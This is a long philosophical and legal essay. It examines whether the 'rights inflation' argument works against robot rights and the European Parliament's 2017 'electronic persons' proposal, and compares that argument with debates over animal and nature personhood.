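# Rights inflation as an objection to robot rights and electronic personhood

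## The argument that too many rights cheapen rights

Rights inflation is the claim that adding rights, or holders of rights, lowers the value of rights in general. Critics say that proliferation, the neutral term for this growth in number, leads to devaluation, a loss of moral or rhetorical force. The name comes from monetary inflation, in which a government prints too many notes and each one buys less. Critics first raised the objection against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948, and against the longer lists of rights that followed. It can also be raised against the European Parliament's suggestion in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons".

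### Rights and legal persons

A right secures a freedom, protection or benefit for its holder, usually by placing a duty on someone else. If a tenant has a right to working heating, for example, the landlord has a duty to repair it. Legislatures, courts and treaties create legal rights. Moral rights, if they exist, exist because good moral reasons support them, regardless of the law. Human rights can be legal, moral or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Rights* gives them four defining features: they are rights, they come in lists, all people have them, and they have high priority. That priority is not absolute, and when the right to privacy conflicts with the right to life, the right to life generally takes precedence.

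Most rights are mundane. The philosopher Rowan Cruft begins *Human Rights, Human Agency and Respect* with the right to park in a space one has paid for and a fouled footballer's right to a free kick. Nobody seems to think that the right to a free kick cheapens the right not to be tortured. So the inflation argument must be about the label "human right" or "fundamental right" and the prestige it carries.

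Legal personhood is the capacity to have rights and duties in a legal system. Companies are perhaps the most common non-human example, as the blog post *The Virginia Incident* (2022) points out. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) shows that rights need not be granted all at once by pointing to children, who are legal persons but cannot vote or sue, and to women, who long lacked the political rights of men. In 2017 the state of Virginia gave delivery robots the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, but no other rights. In The MIT Press Reader's *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, David Gunkel, a philosopher who defends taking robot rights seriously, discusses a proposal by two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, to give household devices such as Alexa a right to privacy in order to protect the family's data. A lawmaker can grant a machine one such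 right without granting any others. A right of way on the pavement is not a human right, and it is hard to see how granting it would cheapen human rights.

### More rights and more holders

Rights can multiply either when people who already hold rights claim new ones or when beings that had none gain rights that others already have.

In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights* (1984), the international lawyer Philip Alston collected examples of new rights claimed for human beings, including rights to tourism, sleep, disarmament and challenging, creative work. Another lawyer, Richard Bilder, had concluded in 1968 that in practice a claim is an international human right if the UN General Assembly declares it to be one. Alston was partly concerned that the Assembly was putting this authority at risk, and he proposed "quality control" as a remedy. It can be hard to tell whether a right is new, though.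 Advocates of the right to tourism derived it from the right to rest and to paid holidays, which was already in the Universal Declaration. A court can also enlarge an old right by interpretation without announcing a new one, for instance by treating noise from night flights as a breach of the right to private life.

Existing rights can also be extended to new holders without adding to the list of rights, as when Virginia gave delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. The classic texts contain little about this kind of growth. According to its contents page, Carl Wellman's *The Proliferation of Rights*, first published in 1999, has seven chapters. One covers animals and the environment, and most of the others cover new rights for people (human rights, civil rights, women's rights and medical rights).

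Robot rights raise the question of who can hold rights, and critics fear a different harm there. *Robot Rights without Human Frights* (Raffael Fasel, 2025) describes critics who think that rights or personhood for AI would blur the line between humans and machines and so erode the status of human beings. Someone who objects to a right to tourism worries that rights will look trivial, while someone who objects to a robot's right to liberty may worry that humans will look less special. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other, so a good argument against a right to tourism is not thereby an argument against robot rights.

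### The steps of the argument

Each of the main authors stresses a different part of the argument. Put together, the parts run like this:

1. Human rights have special force because they are few and weighty. The political theorist Maurice Cranston supplies the weight: a human right is a matter of "paramount importance".
2. As the number of rights grows, weak claims get in. Wellman supplies the reason, which is that nothing can stop a speaker from asserting any right that comes to mind.
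3. People cannot tell the weak claims from the strong ones. The philosopher James Griffin explains why: the term "human right" has hardly any agreed criteria of use.
4. All rights therefore lose force, the strong along with the weak. Michael Ignatieff, a historian and political writer, draws this conclusion about what he calls a "defensible core" of rights.

The argument depends less on rights being few than the comparison with money suggests. Extra banknotes lower the value of money even when every note is genuine, but these authors don't need to claim that extra genuine rights do the same. They object to claims that should never have counted as human rights, and to the damage these do to the rest. A closer comparison is with a mint that mixes cheap metal into its coins until people distrust the whole currency. Mark Hannam (2008), reviewing Griffin's *On Human Rights*, calls this "debasement".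 The difference matters later because the remedy for debasement is to test whether each claimed right is genuine, rather than to limit the number of rights.

### Cranston and Ignatieff on welfare rights

In 1967, Cranston criticized the Universal Declaration for adding economic and social rights to the older civil and political ones, such as the right to a fair trial. Cranston argued that a human right must be universal, practicable and of paramount importance, and that welfare rights failed these tests. On this view, an overloaded declaration pushes *all* talk of human rights into a "twilight world of utopian aspiration". The reasoning seems to be that readers judge a declaration as a whole, so if it contains promises that a poor government plainly cannot keep, they learn to treat the ban on torture as one more hope for the future. The economist Friedrich Hayek had likewise predicted a year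 earlier that solemnly proclaiming social and economic rights would destroy respect for the concept of a right.

This argument has some merit. A government can comply with a ban on torture immediately by stopping the practice, while a guarantee of social security requires money and administrators. But the objection concerns promises that nobody can keep, and even a short list of rights could contain those.

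In the Tanner lecture *Human Rights*, Ignatieff defines rights inflation as the tendency to turn anything desirable into a right, and holds that it erodes the legitimacy of core rights, those strictly necessary for any life whatever. Ignatieff takes these to be the civil and political rights of free speech, free assembly and property, which come first because people need them in order to fight for everything else. As evidence, Ignatieff cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. Ignatieff adds that a free press and an opposition would have forced China's government to correct its course during the Great Leap Forward, in which between 23 and 30 million people died.

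This is a good argument for giving free speech priority, but a weak one for the claim that adding rights cheapens existing ones. Sen's observation, if it holds, shows that civil rights help to secure food, not that declaring a right to food weakens free speech. Ignatieff gives that erosion one sentence and no example. He also concedes that people can exercise individual rights effectively only within some framework of collective provision, which makes it awkward to treat that provision as a threat.

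### Wellman's mixed verdict

Wellman is less hostile to the growth of rights than the title of his book suggests. The subtitle is "Moral Progress or Empty Rhetoric?", and the publisher's abstract describes some of the growth since the Second World War as legitimate and helpful, and some as illusory and unproductive. The book closes with alternatives to the appeal to rights. A later critic of the inflation argument quotes Wellman's admission that there is no effective and unprejudiced way to keep public speakers from claiming whatever rights they like. According to the same critic, Wellman advised people to argue longer before making claims and to be choosier about turning them into law, so that legal rights stay at "a manageable number".

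On this view, anyone may claim a right for a robot, but a parliament should be slow to enact it. The view also depends on what "manageable" means, since a number of rights can be unmanageable for reasons unrelated to their moral force, such as courts having too many cases.

### Griffin on a debased language

The most developed version of the argument is Griffin's, in *On Human Rights* (2008) and a later chapter for Ernst and Heilinger's collection *The Philosophy of Human Rights* (2012). Griffin argues that medieval jurists spoke of natural rights against a background of natural law and Christian metaphysics, which the philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries dropped without replacing. This left only the idea of a right that people have simply because they are human, which settles very few hard cases. In his review *Human Rights for Liberals* (2010), Pavlos Eleftheriadis quotes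 Griffin's description of the result as "criterionless" and his alarm at the "runaway growth" in what the term covers.

Claims to human rights multiply for several reasons. People believe, mistakenly in Griffin's view, that human rights mark out whatever matters most in morality, so every group wants its own main concern on the list. They also believe, with better reason, that recognition as a human right is a good first step towards a legal right. A right also lets a person in need insist on help rather than beg for it. Griffin thinks these features have done great good as well as great harm. Hannam illustrates the harm with public holidays and free admission to art galleries. There may be a good case for both, but calling them human rights adds nothing to that case and risks bringing human rights into disrepute.

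Griffin proposes giving the term "human right" a sharper meaning. On his account, human rights protect *normative agency*, the capacity to form a picture of a good life and try to live it. In a passage Cruft quotes, Griffin says that agents must choose their own path through life without being controlled by someone else (autonomy). They also need a minimum of education, information and resources for the choice to be real, and others must not forcibly stop them from pursuing it (liberty). Griffin derives more specific rights from these conditions. Torture violates a human right because it attacks autonomy and liberty, and basic education is a human right because it promotes them. Human rights don't cover the other things a flourishing life requires, however desirable they are.

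Agency alone would leave the boundaries of each right unclear, so Griffin adds a second ground, "practicalities". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, a right should have a boundary without too many complicated bends, include a safety margin, and fit the facts about human nature and society. For example, the right to privacy covers a peeping Tom whom nobody ever notices, even though Griffin thinks he does not hinder the victim's agency, because a rule against all spying best protects against the spying that does.

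Griffin's remedy also settles who holds human rights, which is the part of his argument closest to the question of robot rights. He stipulates that only normative agents hold them, with no exceptions for infants, people with severe mental disabilities or people in a permanent vegetative state, though we have weighty obligations of a different kind to all of them. His reason is practical. People have no way to agree on a few exceptions and then stop, and under the old pressures the exceptions would multiply until the term "human right" was blurred again. This is the clearest inflation argument about the *holders* of rights in these texts.

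Griffin's account excludes infants because they lack normative agency. He admits that an account that included them would not be mistaken as an explanation of human rights, only less useful for tidying up the language. Cruft objects that disrespect towards a severely disabled person wrongs that person directly, even if they were never a full agent. Many readers will feel the same about infants. Griffin's account would also exclude robots without normative agency, but a robot that had it would be hard to exclude on his grounds, since he bases rights on a capacity, although he was writing about human beings.

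Critics also dispute whether Griffin's sharper meaning is precise enough. Eleftheriadis points out that, for Griffin, local negotiation sometimes determines who has to fulfil the right to welfare, and concludes that the new account is indeterminate in the same way as the old one. Hannam doubts that there is any non-arbitrary way to decide which facts about human beings belong to agency. A university education, for example, improves people's capacity to think and choose, but it is unclear whether this makes it a human right or only a benefit.

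### A test for genuine rights has to come first

In the 2012 chapter, Griffin disowned the complaint about numbers. He wrote that he had no view about how many human rights there are and did not know how to count them, since the total depends on how abstractly they are worded. Freedom of expression, for example, is one right, or a dozen if someone lists speech, print, broadcasting and so on separately. People use "proliferation" as a complaint only because they suspect that some declared rights are "not true rights".

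On Griffin's reading, someone who opposes a right for robots because it would inflate rights already assumes that the right is not genuine, which is the point in dispute. The critic therefore needs to apply a test of genuine rights before raising inflation. If the robot's right fails that test, the failure is reason enough to reject it, and if it passes, the critic no longer has grounds to suspect that it isn't genuine.

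Critics of rights inflation also have no agreed test for which claims should count as rights. Cranston excludes welfare rights, and Ignatieff leaves them out of his core rights. Griffin, who worries about the debasement of rights as much as either of them, includes a right to minimum provision.

The argument still gives a reason to be strict in doubtful cases if people cannot tell true rights from false ones, because recognising a false right would then also damage the true ones. But this depends on how people actually respond when they hear more and more rights declared, which no analysis of the concept of a right can establish.

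### Crowding out, conflict and liability shields

Three other worries often travel with devaluation, and each would need different evidence.

Crowding out is the loss of attention, money or court time for existing rights when new claims compete for them. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk make this complaint in the title of their 2020 paper, *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes a milder version of it, arguing that debate about the inner properties of future machines can divert attention from the harm that existing systems do now, but that this is no reason to stop inquiring into machine moral status (whether a machine's interests could count morally for its own sake). A judge who spends a week on a robot's lawsuit has a week less for a tenant's, so the tenant waits longer, even though the tenant's right has as much moral force as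 before.

Rights conflict when one holder's right can be honoured only by limiting another's. If a delivery robot and a wheelchair user meet on a narrow pavement, and each has a pedestrian's right to pass, one of them must back up. The case is difficult only because both claims have some force, so it does not show that rights have been devalued. Ignatieff treats such trade-offs as a normal part of living with rights.

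A liability shield is an artificial legal person that people use to escape responsibility for harm they cause. If the law made a delivery robot itself liable for injuring somebody, its owner could tell the victim to sue a machine that has no money. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* mentions the danger of humans using electronic agents to avoid punishment they deserve. This problem comes from the duties that go with legal personhood, and it would be just as serious if the robot had no significant rights.

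Josh Gellers, who defends rights for non-humans, lists three common objections in OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights*: corporations will evade liability, the debate is a distraction, and rights are a zero-sum game. The zero-sum objection is the closest to the devaluation argument, but it assumes a fixed supply of rights, so that a right for one group removes a right from another. Under devaluation, everyone would keep the same rights on paper, but those rights would count for less.

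## The case against making robots electronic persons

Europe's dispute over "electronic persons" began with the question of who pays compensation when a robot injures someone and no human seems to be at fault. In February 2017 the European Parliament listed a new legal status for robots among the possible answers. The best-known replies, an academic article from the same year and an open letter from 2018, are much more concerned with accountability than with the value of rights.

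### What the Parliament asked for

In paragraph 59 of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament called on the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider six options. Option (f) was to create, at some later date, a legal status under which the most advanced autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. The other five were more ordinary: compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, limited liability for people who pay into such a fund, a choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

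The resolution was not binding. The law firm Dentons pointed out that the Commission could refuse the request but had to give reasons. In paragraph 56, the Parliament itself placed responsibility with a human and not a robot, "at least at the present stage".

The Parliament's reason was that it feared a gap in liability. A care robot might spend months learning its way around a patient's flat, then take a short cut nobody taught it and knock the patient over. Under the rules the Parliament described, a manufacturer, owner or user is liable if the harm traces back to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. In this case, perhaps nobody could have. The patient could claim under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, but would have to prove the damage, a defect and that the defect caused the damage. A robot that learned as its makers intended may have no defect. The Parliament acknowledged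 that the law could hold owners or manufacturers strictly liable (liable without fault), but doubted that this would be enough.

According to *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, an earlier draft offered electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", but after a backlash from experts the final version referred only to "a specific legal status". The open letter can't have been part of that backlash, since it came more than a year after the vote. Option (f) as adopted includes a duty to make good damage but no rights. Some rights would have to come with the duty, because a robot can't pay compensation unless it can own money, and it needs some way to defend itself in court. But companies have long had these rights, which are very different from a right not to be tortured.

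### Personhood as a useful fiction

The fullest argument against electronic personhood is *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accept that a legal system could make a robot a person, as it could almost anything else, because legal personality is a fiction that the law adopts when it is useful. American courts openly treat corporate personality as such a fiction. The question is therefore whether making robots legal persons would do any good.

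They add that personhood is divisible, so different persons can have different bundles of rights and duties. In the 1940s, the International Court of Justice found that the United Nations was an international person without having all the rights and duties of a state. A legislature that wanted to create electronic persons would likewise have to specify their rights and duties. If it simply declared robots to be "persons", courts would have to work these out afterwards.

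Legal rights and duties also need a means of enforcement to work in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and these have some effect because anyone in the country may sue on nature's behalf. The UN was recognized as able to bring claims decades before anyone confirmed that it must answer for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable procedure for suing it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear that robots would likewise have rights they could use against people and duties that people could not enforce against them.

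To decide whether the fiction is worth having, they set out three purposes of a legal system:

1. It furthers the material interests of the legal persons it recognises.
2. It turns sufficiently weighty moral rights and obligations into legal ones.
3. If equally weighty moral rights of two kinds of entity conflict, it prefers those of human beings.

The authors acknowledge that the third purpose is a mild form of speciesism. It works as a tie-breaker, so it would matter only if robots had moral rights as weighty as ours. They doubt that any current robot has moral rights, and they argue that people could decide not to build robots that do. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first purpose. This is awkward because a robot's interests would count as soon as the law recognised it as a person. The authors avoid this problem by judging the change from the standpoint of existing legal persons.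 This seems reasonable for machines with no interests of their own, but it would be a poor way to decide the case of a being that had them, since some humans were once denied the law's protection too.

### The International Tin Council

Their main example of what can go wrong is the International Tin Council, an organisation that a group of states created with a legal personality separate from their own. The states used it to try to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts while the plan looked promising, and could not pay them when the price of tin collapsed.

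The creditors could not sue the Council in an English court, and a judgment against it would have been useless anyway because it had nothing to pay with. So they sued the member states. In October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims because their contracts were with the Council, which was a separate legal person from its members. The judges found no English precedent for disregarding that separation, and no rule of international law that made members responsible for the organisation's debts. The creditors could now recover their money only if the states chose to pay as part of a diplomatic settlement.

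Courts sometimes look behind an artificial person to the real people, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In 1926 a tribunal of the United States and Great Britain did so for the Cayuga, a tribe that had legal personality in New York but not in international law. But the treaty that set up the tribunal allowed it to apply general principles of fairness, which the judges in the tin case were not allowed to do. Even where the law allows veil-piercing, judges tend to use it sparingly.

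A delivery firm could put a robot in the Council's place by registering it as an electronic person and giving it €20,000. If the robot then hit a cyclist whose care would cost €300,000, the cyclist would collect €20,000 from the robot, and nothing from the firm if the law treated the robot as the only party responsible. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect that businesses would notice this and design robots to take on legally risky work.

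This is a strong warning against careless drafting, but a weaker objection to every possible form of electronic personhood. The creditors lost partly because the Council was a new kind of body, and a legislature that anticipated the problem could make owners liable for whatever the robot failed to pay. The Parliament anticipated part of the problem, insisting in paragraph 52 that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not limit a victim's compensation merely because a non-human caused the harm. Yet option (c) offered limited liability to manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund, which could shield them without making the robot a person.

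The other objection is harder to resolve through careful drafting of the law. A company always has people behind it, but a robot might one day operate with no human directing it. A court that pierced the veil, looking past the robot's legal personality for people to hold liable, would then find nobody. Someone would have to represent the robot in a lawsuit. It would also need money, and an account funded by its makers at the start could run out. A court can imprison a person who cannot pay, or accept an apology, but neither would mean much with a robot.

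### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, wrote the open letter in March 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI. In a call for signatures in *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) explained that the strategy might include legal personality for robots and that the letter was meant to prevent this.

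Reports disagree about how many people signed, mostly because the list kept growing. The call for signatures mentions more than 100 names. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and gives 156 signatories, a figure the outlet still used in mid-May. The journalist Pascal Hansens counted 162 on 13 April in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. The total had reached 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a legal scholar who had just signed.

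UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the whole letter in translation. The signatories supported regulating robots, and they began by calling for European rules to keep people safe while encouraging innovation. Their first objection was factual. They thought the Parliament had overrated the most advanced robots and so wrongly believed that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They blamed science fiction, sensational press coverage and a shallow understanding of how such machines learn.

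They then took three existing models of legal status and rejected each:

- **The natural person.** A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. The signatories held that this would clash with human rights and contradict both the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **The legal entity, such as a company.** A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
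- **The trust.** This is an arrangement in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. It is complicated, would not settle who is liable, and still needs a human trustee in the end.

The objection to the company model seems to conflict with the rest of the letter. If people can always trace a robot's harm to a manufacturer or owner, as the signatories suggest, then there are human beings behind the robot after all. Being responsible for a robot may not make an owner its representative, in the way that a director represents a company, but a law could appoint a representative.

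The human-rights objection is also incomplete, because the signatories don't explain why a robot's right to dignity would contradict anybody else's. The Convention already protects the property of companies, so giving rights to a non-human doesn't by itself contradict the text. The RENFORCE Blog post offers two possible explanations: robots don't share the history and philosophy that support human rights, and their rights might restrict the rights of people. Such a restriction would be an ordinary conflict of rights.

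The objection is strange because the Parliament had not proposed human rights for robots. A few days after the letter appeared, Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who drafted the 2017 report, replied, according to Hansens, that the Parliament had only asked for a study of the options and that the experts had read only part of the report. Delvaux herself preferred a different approach, which makes the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it.

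### Neither text argues from devaluation

The open letter objects that the case for electronic personhood rests on factual errors, that the legal models for it are unsuitable, and that it would conflict with human rights. It does not claim that electronic persons would devalue rights in general, and its objection about conflict assumes that the rights on both sides still have force.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant come closer to the inflation objection. They warn that adding legal persons can sometimes come at the expense of existing ones, and that it could weaken the legal protection of humans. They are describing weaker protection against robots, not a general devaluation of rights. An injured cyclist's right to compensation is worth little when the debtor is an electronic person with no assets, but it is worth as much as before when the debtor is a human driver. Devaluation would lower its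 value in both cases. The remedy is also different, because a robot with enough money to pay would solve the cyclist's problem however many electronic persons there were.

Later accounts describe the dispute differently. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* presents Bryson as worried about crowding out, in which legal status for machines would shift attention away from humans. In The MIT Press Reader, Gunkel treats the resolution and the letter as two sides of the debate over whether robots are persons or tools. He says the resolution aimed at social inclusion and legal integration, but the Parliament's stated purpose was to make sure that someone pays for damage.

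The closest argument to rights inflation in this literature is more recent. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), equating AI with oppressed humans "risks trivializing the moral achievement of human rights". This worry about devaluation fits the inflation label reasonably well, but it concerns the comparison between machines and enslaved or excluded people. A parliament could give a robot a bank account and an insurance policy without making that comparison.

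### The case for a limited status

Defenders of electronic personhood can accept much of the criticism and propose a more limited status. Robohub's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a person* describes one modelled on the company. A sufficiently sophisticated robot could earn money, own assets, pay taxes and take part in lawsuits, and its creators would have duties to it and to others, much as company directors do. The robot would remain partly an object, because somebody could own its body. The legal scholar Roger Michalski notes that courts once tied corporations to their human owners too, and only gradually came to treat them as independent parties to lawsuits.

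Making robots legal persons doesn't require giving them human rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person that the debate often mixes up. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, for practical purposes and can abolish them. It recognises natural persons rather than creating them, and their basic rights rest on facts about what they are. The letter's human-rights objection applies to robots treated as natural persons, but not to robots treated as fictional persons.

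Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, goes further and separates accountability from personhood. In ancient Rome an enslaved person was legally a thing, yet could do business with a *peculium*, a sum of money or property set aside by the head of the household. This protected the people who traded with the slave and kept the slave's bargains from ruining the master. A modern version, like registration or insurance, would attach a fund to a robot without making the robot a person. Pagallo also faults Bryson, Diamantis and Grant for inferring that whoever cannot be accountable should not be a person. Young children are legal persons whether or not they can answer for their contracts.

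The example of children gives limited support to electronic personhood. Children are legal persons because they matter for their own sake, whether or not they can pay for anything. The Parliament presented electronic personhood as a way to compensate victims, not as recognition that robots matter for their own sake. If the status failed to compensate victims, the reason for having it would be gone.

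In a later blog post, Bryson gives a more basic reply to the limited version. She argues that law keeps order mainly by deterring people, and that no penalty a court can impose will matter to an AI system. A programmer can instruct a machine to avoid jail, but can't make it dread losing years of a short life as a human does. Companies respond to the law only because the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong. She concludes that whoever chooses to let a system run autonomously should face the fine or the prison sentence. She also says developers should keep secure records of how they built and trained the system, and of what it did, so that courts can establish what happened.

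This reply is convincing about punishment, but less so about compensation. An insurer can pay the cyclist whether or not the robot fears anything, and an owner who loses the robot's fund after an accident has a reason to be careful next time. But these benefits come from the insurance and the fund, which the Parliament's other options would have provided without creating a new kind of person. Personhood would add something mainly where a robot has no identifiable owner, or where it makes contracts that its owner should not have to honour in full. The second case is close to the liability shield that critics feared.

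### What Europe did instead

The Commission did not take up the suggestion. When it published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, it announced ethical guidelines and guidance on product liability. Pagallo noted that the announcement did not mention electronic personhood. The letter was less than three weeks old by then, so it is hard to tell whether it made any difference.

The Parliament then dropped the idea. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, reasoning that the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, of November 2021, went further. It advised governments not to give AI systems legal personality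 and to keep ultimate responsibility with people or legal entities such as companies.

The EU has since replaced the 1985 directive whose limits had worried the Parliament. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The patient whom the care robot knocked over would therefore have a much better chance against the manufacturer than in 2017. But the claim would still require an actual or presumed defect, and without one the patient would have to rely on national law.

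## The same argument about animals and nature

The European Parliament dropped electronic personhood because it came to see the status as unnecessary. Several American states have gone further and passed laws against AI personhood. The earliest of these laws also covered animals and rivers, because the dispute over new rights-holders began with them. The legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed rights for forests, oceans and rivers in 1972, and by the early 1980s animal lawyers wanted courts to treat animals as persons. Liebman (2026) recounts this history in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. He is a law professor who supports the animals' cause and chairs a programme called Justice for Animals.

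### Can only agents hold rights?

Wellman counted animal rights among those that had proliferated. In *Real Rights*, Wellman (1995) argued that only agents can hold rights, so children and people with limited mental capacities can have only limited rights, and foetuses, the dead and groups can have none. On this theory, most claims of animal rights would seem to belong to the part of the proliferation that he considered illusory, since a hen or a trout is at best a very limited agent.

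Other writers reached a similar result without mentioning proliferation. Joel Feinberg's essay *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* discusses the jurist John Chipman Gray, who thought that animals can have neither rights nor duties because they are not moral agents. Cohen's *Do animals have rights?* (1997) defines a right as a claim that a moral agent makes, or could make, under principles that govern both parties, and concludes that the concept is essentially human. Neither argument depends on the inflation argument's further claim that talk of animals' rights damages genuine ones.

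Many humans aren't moral agents either, so this argument would deny them rights too. The will theory, on which holding a right means controlling someone else's duty, has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, it excludes children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in a coma, and the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that the theory must be false because children evidently do have rights. The rival interest theory ties rights to duties that protect something typically good for the holder. Matthew Kramer's version, quoted in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, includes non-human animals among the possible holders.

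### The humans Griffin leaves out

This problem is especially awkward for Griffin, who adopted a strict test to rescue the language of human rights. Ryland (2022), in *Whose rights are they anyway?*, explains that a normative agent must be able to reflect on its choices and give reasons for preferring one to another. As far as anyone knows, no animal can do this. People with advanced dementia can't either, so they join the infants and severely disabled people whom Griffin excludes.

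Griffin offers two defences against the charge that this leaves them unprotected. First, children acquire rights in stages as they acquire agency, so a child a few years old already has some. Second, the remaining humans may have general moral rights simply because they are human, and these would be "just as good" in practice.

Ryland answers the first defence by imagining Anne, a child who is gaining agency, and Brad, who is losing it to dementia. At some point their abilities could be exactly alike. Ryland argues that giving rights to Anne and not to Brad would then be arbitrary discrimination, comparable to sexism or racism, because they differ only in whether they are gaining or losing agency. I don't see an easy way for Griffin to answer this. If Anne has rights because of the small degree of agency she already has, Brad should have them too. If she has them because of her potential,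 so should a foetus, but Griffin excludes foetuses.

The second defence makes it hard to exclude animals. If the other moral rights are to be as strong as human rights, they need an equally weighty basis other than normative agency. Ryland suggests sentience (the capacity to have good or bad experiences), self-awareness or having interests. But many animals are sentient and have interests, so they would qualify for rights as strong as ours. Griffin could insist on membership of the human species, as his wording suggests, but he would then have to explain why species matters where agency is absent. And if the second set of rights is as strong as the first, the strict test only limits which rights can be called "human rights".

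A strict test for having rights keeps the term precise but leaves out some humans, while a test loose enough to include every human will probably include some animals. According to a review of the collection *The Moral Rights of Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mylan Engel argues that if all humans have moral rights, many animals must have them too, because they share the properties that give humans their rights.

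Philosophers have tried several ways out:

- **Judge individuals by their kind.** Cohen argues that animals are not the kind of being that is a moral agent. A baby is, so it keeps its rights. Nobis (2016), in *Tom Regan on 'Kind' Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*, examines this argument. Its weak point is that it doesn't explain why an individual should benefit from a capacity that only others of its kind have.
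- **Accept the animals.** In the essay *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), the philosopher Tom Regan gives an equal right to respectful treatment to every "subject-of-a-life", roughly any conscious being with a welfare of its own.
- **Give unequal rights.** Moore (2002), in *The Unequal Case for Animal Rights*, argues that beings who are not moral agents have rights, but lesser ones. This seems to make an infant's rights weaker than an adult's, which many people will find as hard to accept as Griffin's exclusion.

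A looser test need not bring back the debasement that Griffin feared. *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) defends a less strict account than his against this charge, partly by considering people trapped in bodies that no longer function. That defence seems right, because Griffin wanted a criterion and the capacity to suffer is one, even if a great many beings have it. Rights would proliferate under this criterion, but people could still tell a genuine right from a false one.

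### Courts and vulnerable people

In court, the dispute has been about who counts as a person. The lawyer Steven Wise argued that some animals are entitled to liberty and bodily integrity because they have the advanced cognitive abilities needed for autonomy. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that sentience is enough. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected a habeas corpus petition that challenged the detention of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as unlawful.

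American courts have consistently rejected animal personhood, according to Liebman, citing the historical exclusion of animals, the intentions of the people who wrote constitutions and statutes, dictionary definitions, and the idea that only humans and their legal creations can be persons. Liebman does not list devaluation among the courts' reasons. Animals have won a few cases in Argentina, Colombia and India, as Gellers notes in *Rights for Robots* (2021).

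Richard Cupp, an American law professor who bases personhood on a social contract among humans, raises a worry closer to devaluation. He fears that if judges grant an animal personhood because it is intelligent, society may eventually value humans with severe cognitive impairments by their intelligence too. Because the danger would come from the reason for granting personhood, a ruling for a single elephant could cause it.

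This doesn't follow logically, since a court can treat autonomy as enough for personhood without requiring it. But Cupp's fear is about how attitudes change over decades, and it has some force against Wise, who argues from cognitive ability. It has much less force against Francione or Regan, because a person with advanced dementia can still suffer. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues the reverse, that Kantian ethics must protect all sentient animals to protect vulnerable humans.

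### The American laws against personhood

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". She replaced it within a week, apparently because the wording could have covered humans, who are animals, and companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. The new version specified nonhuman animals and did not affect existing companies. The governor signed it in March, and it became the first law of its kind.

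North Dakota followed in 2023. The original bill declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to nature, AI, animals and even corporations. As passed, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) only excludes nature, AI, animals and objects from the definition of "person". Liebman points out that this definition is a rule for interpreting the state's statutes and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood.

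Utah's 2024 law is broader. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids courts, local governments, agencies and the legislature itself to grant or recognise personhood for a list of things that includes AI, nonhuman animals, weather and astronomical objects. Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* describes the bill as a response to campaigners who wanted rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Opponents argued in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law was vague and unconstitutional. A judge dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not one the court could decide.

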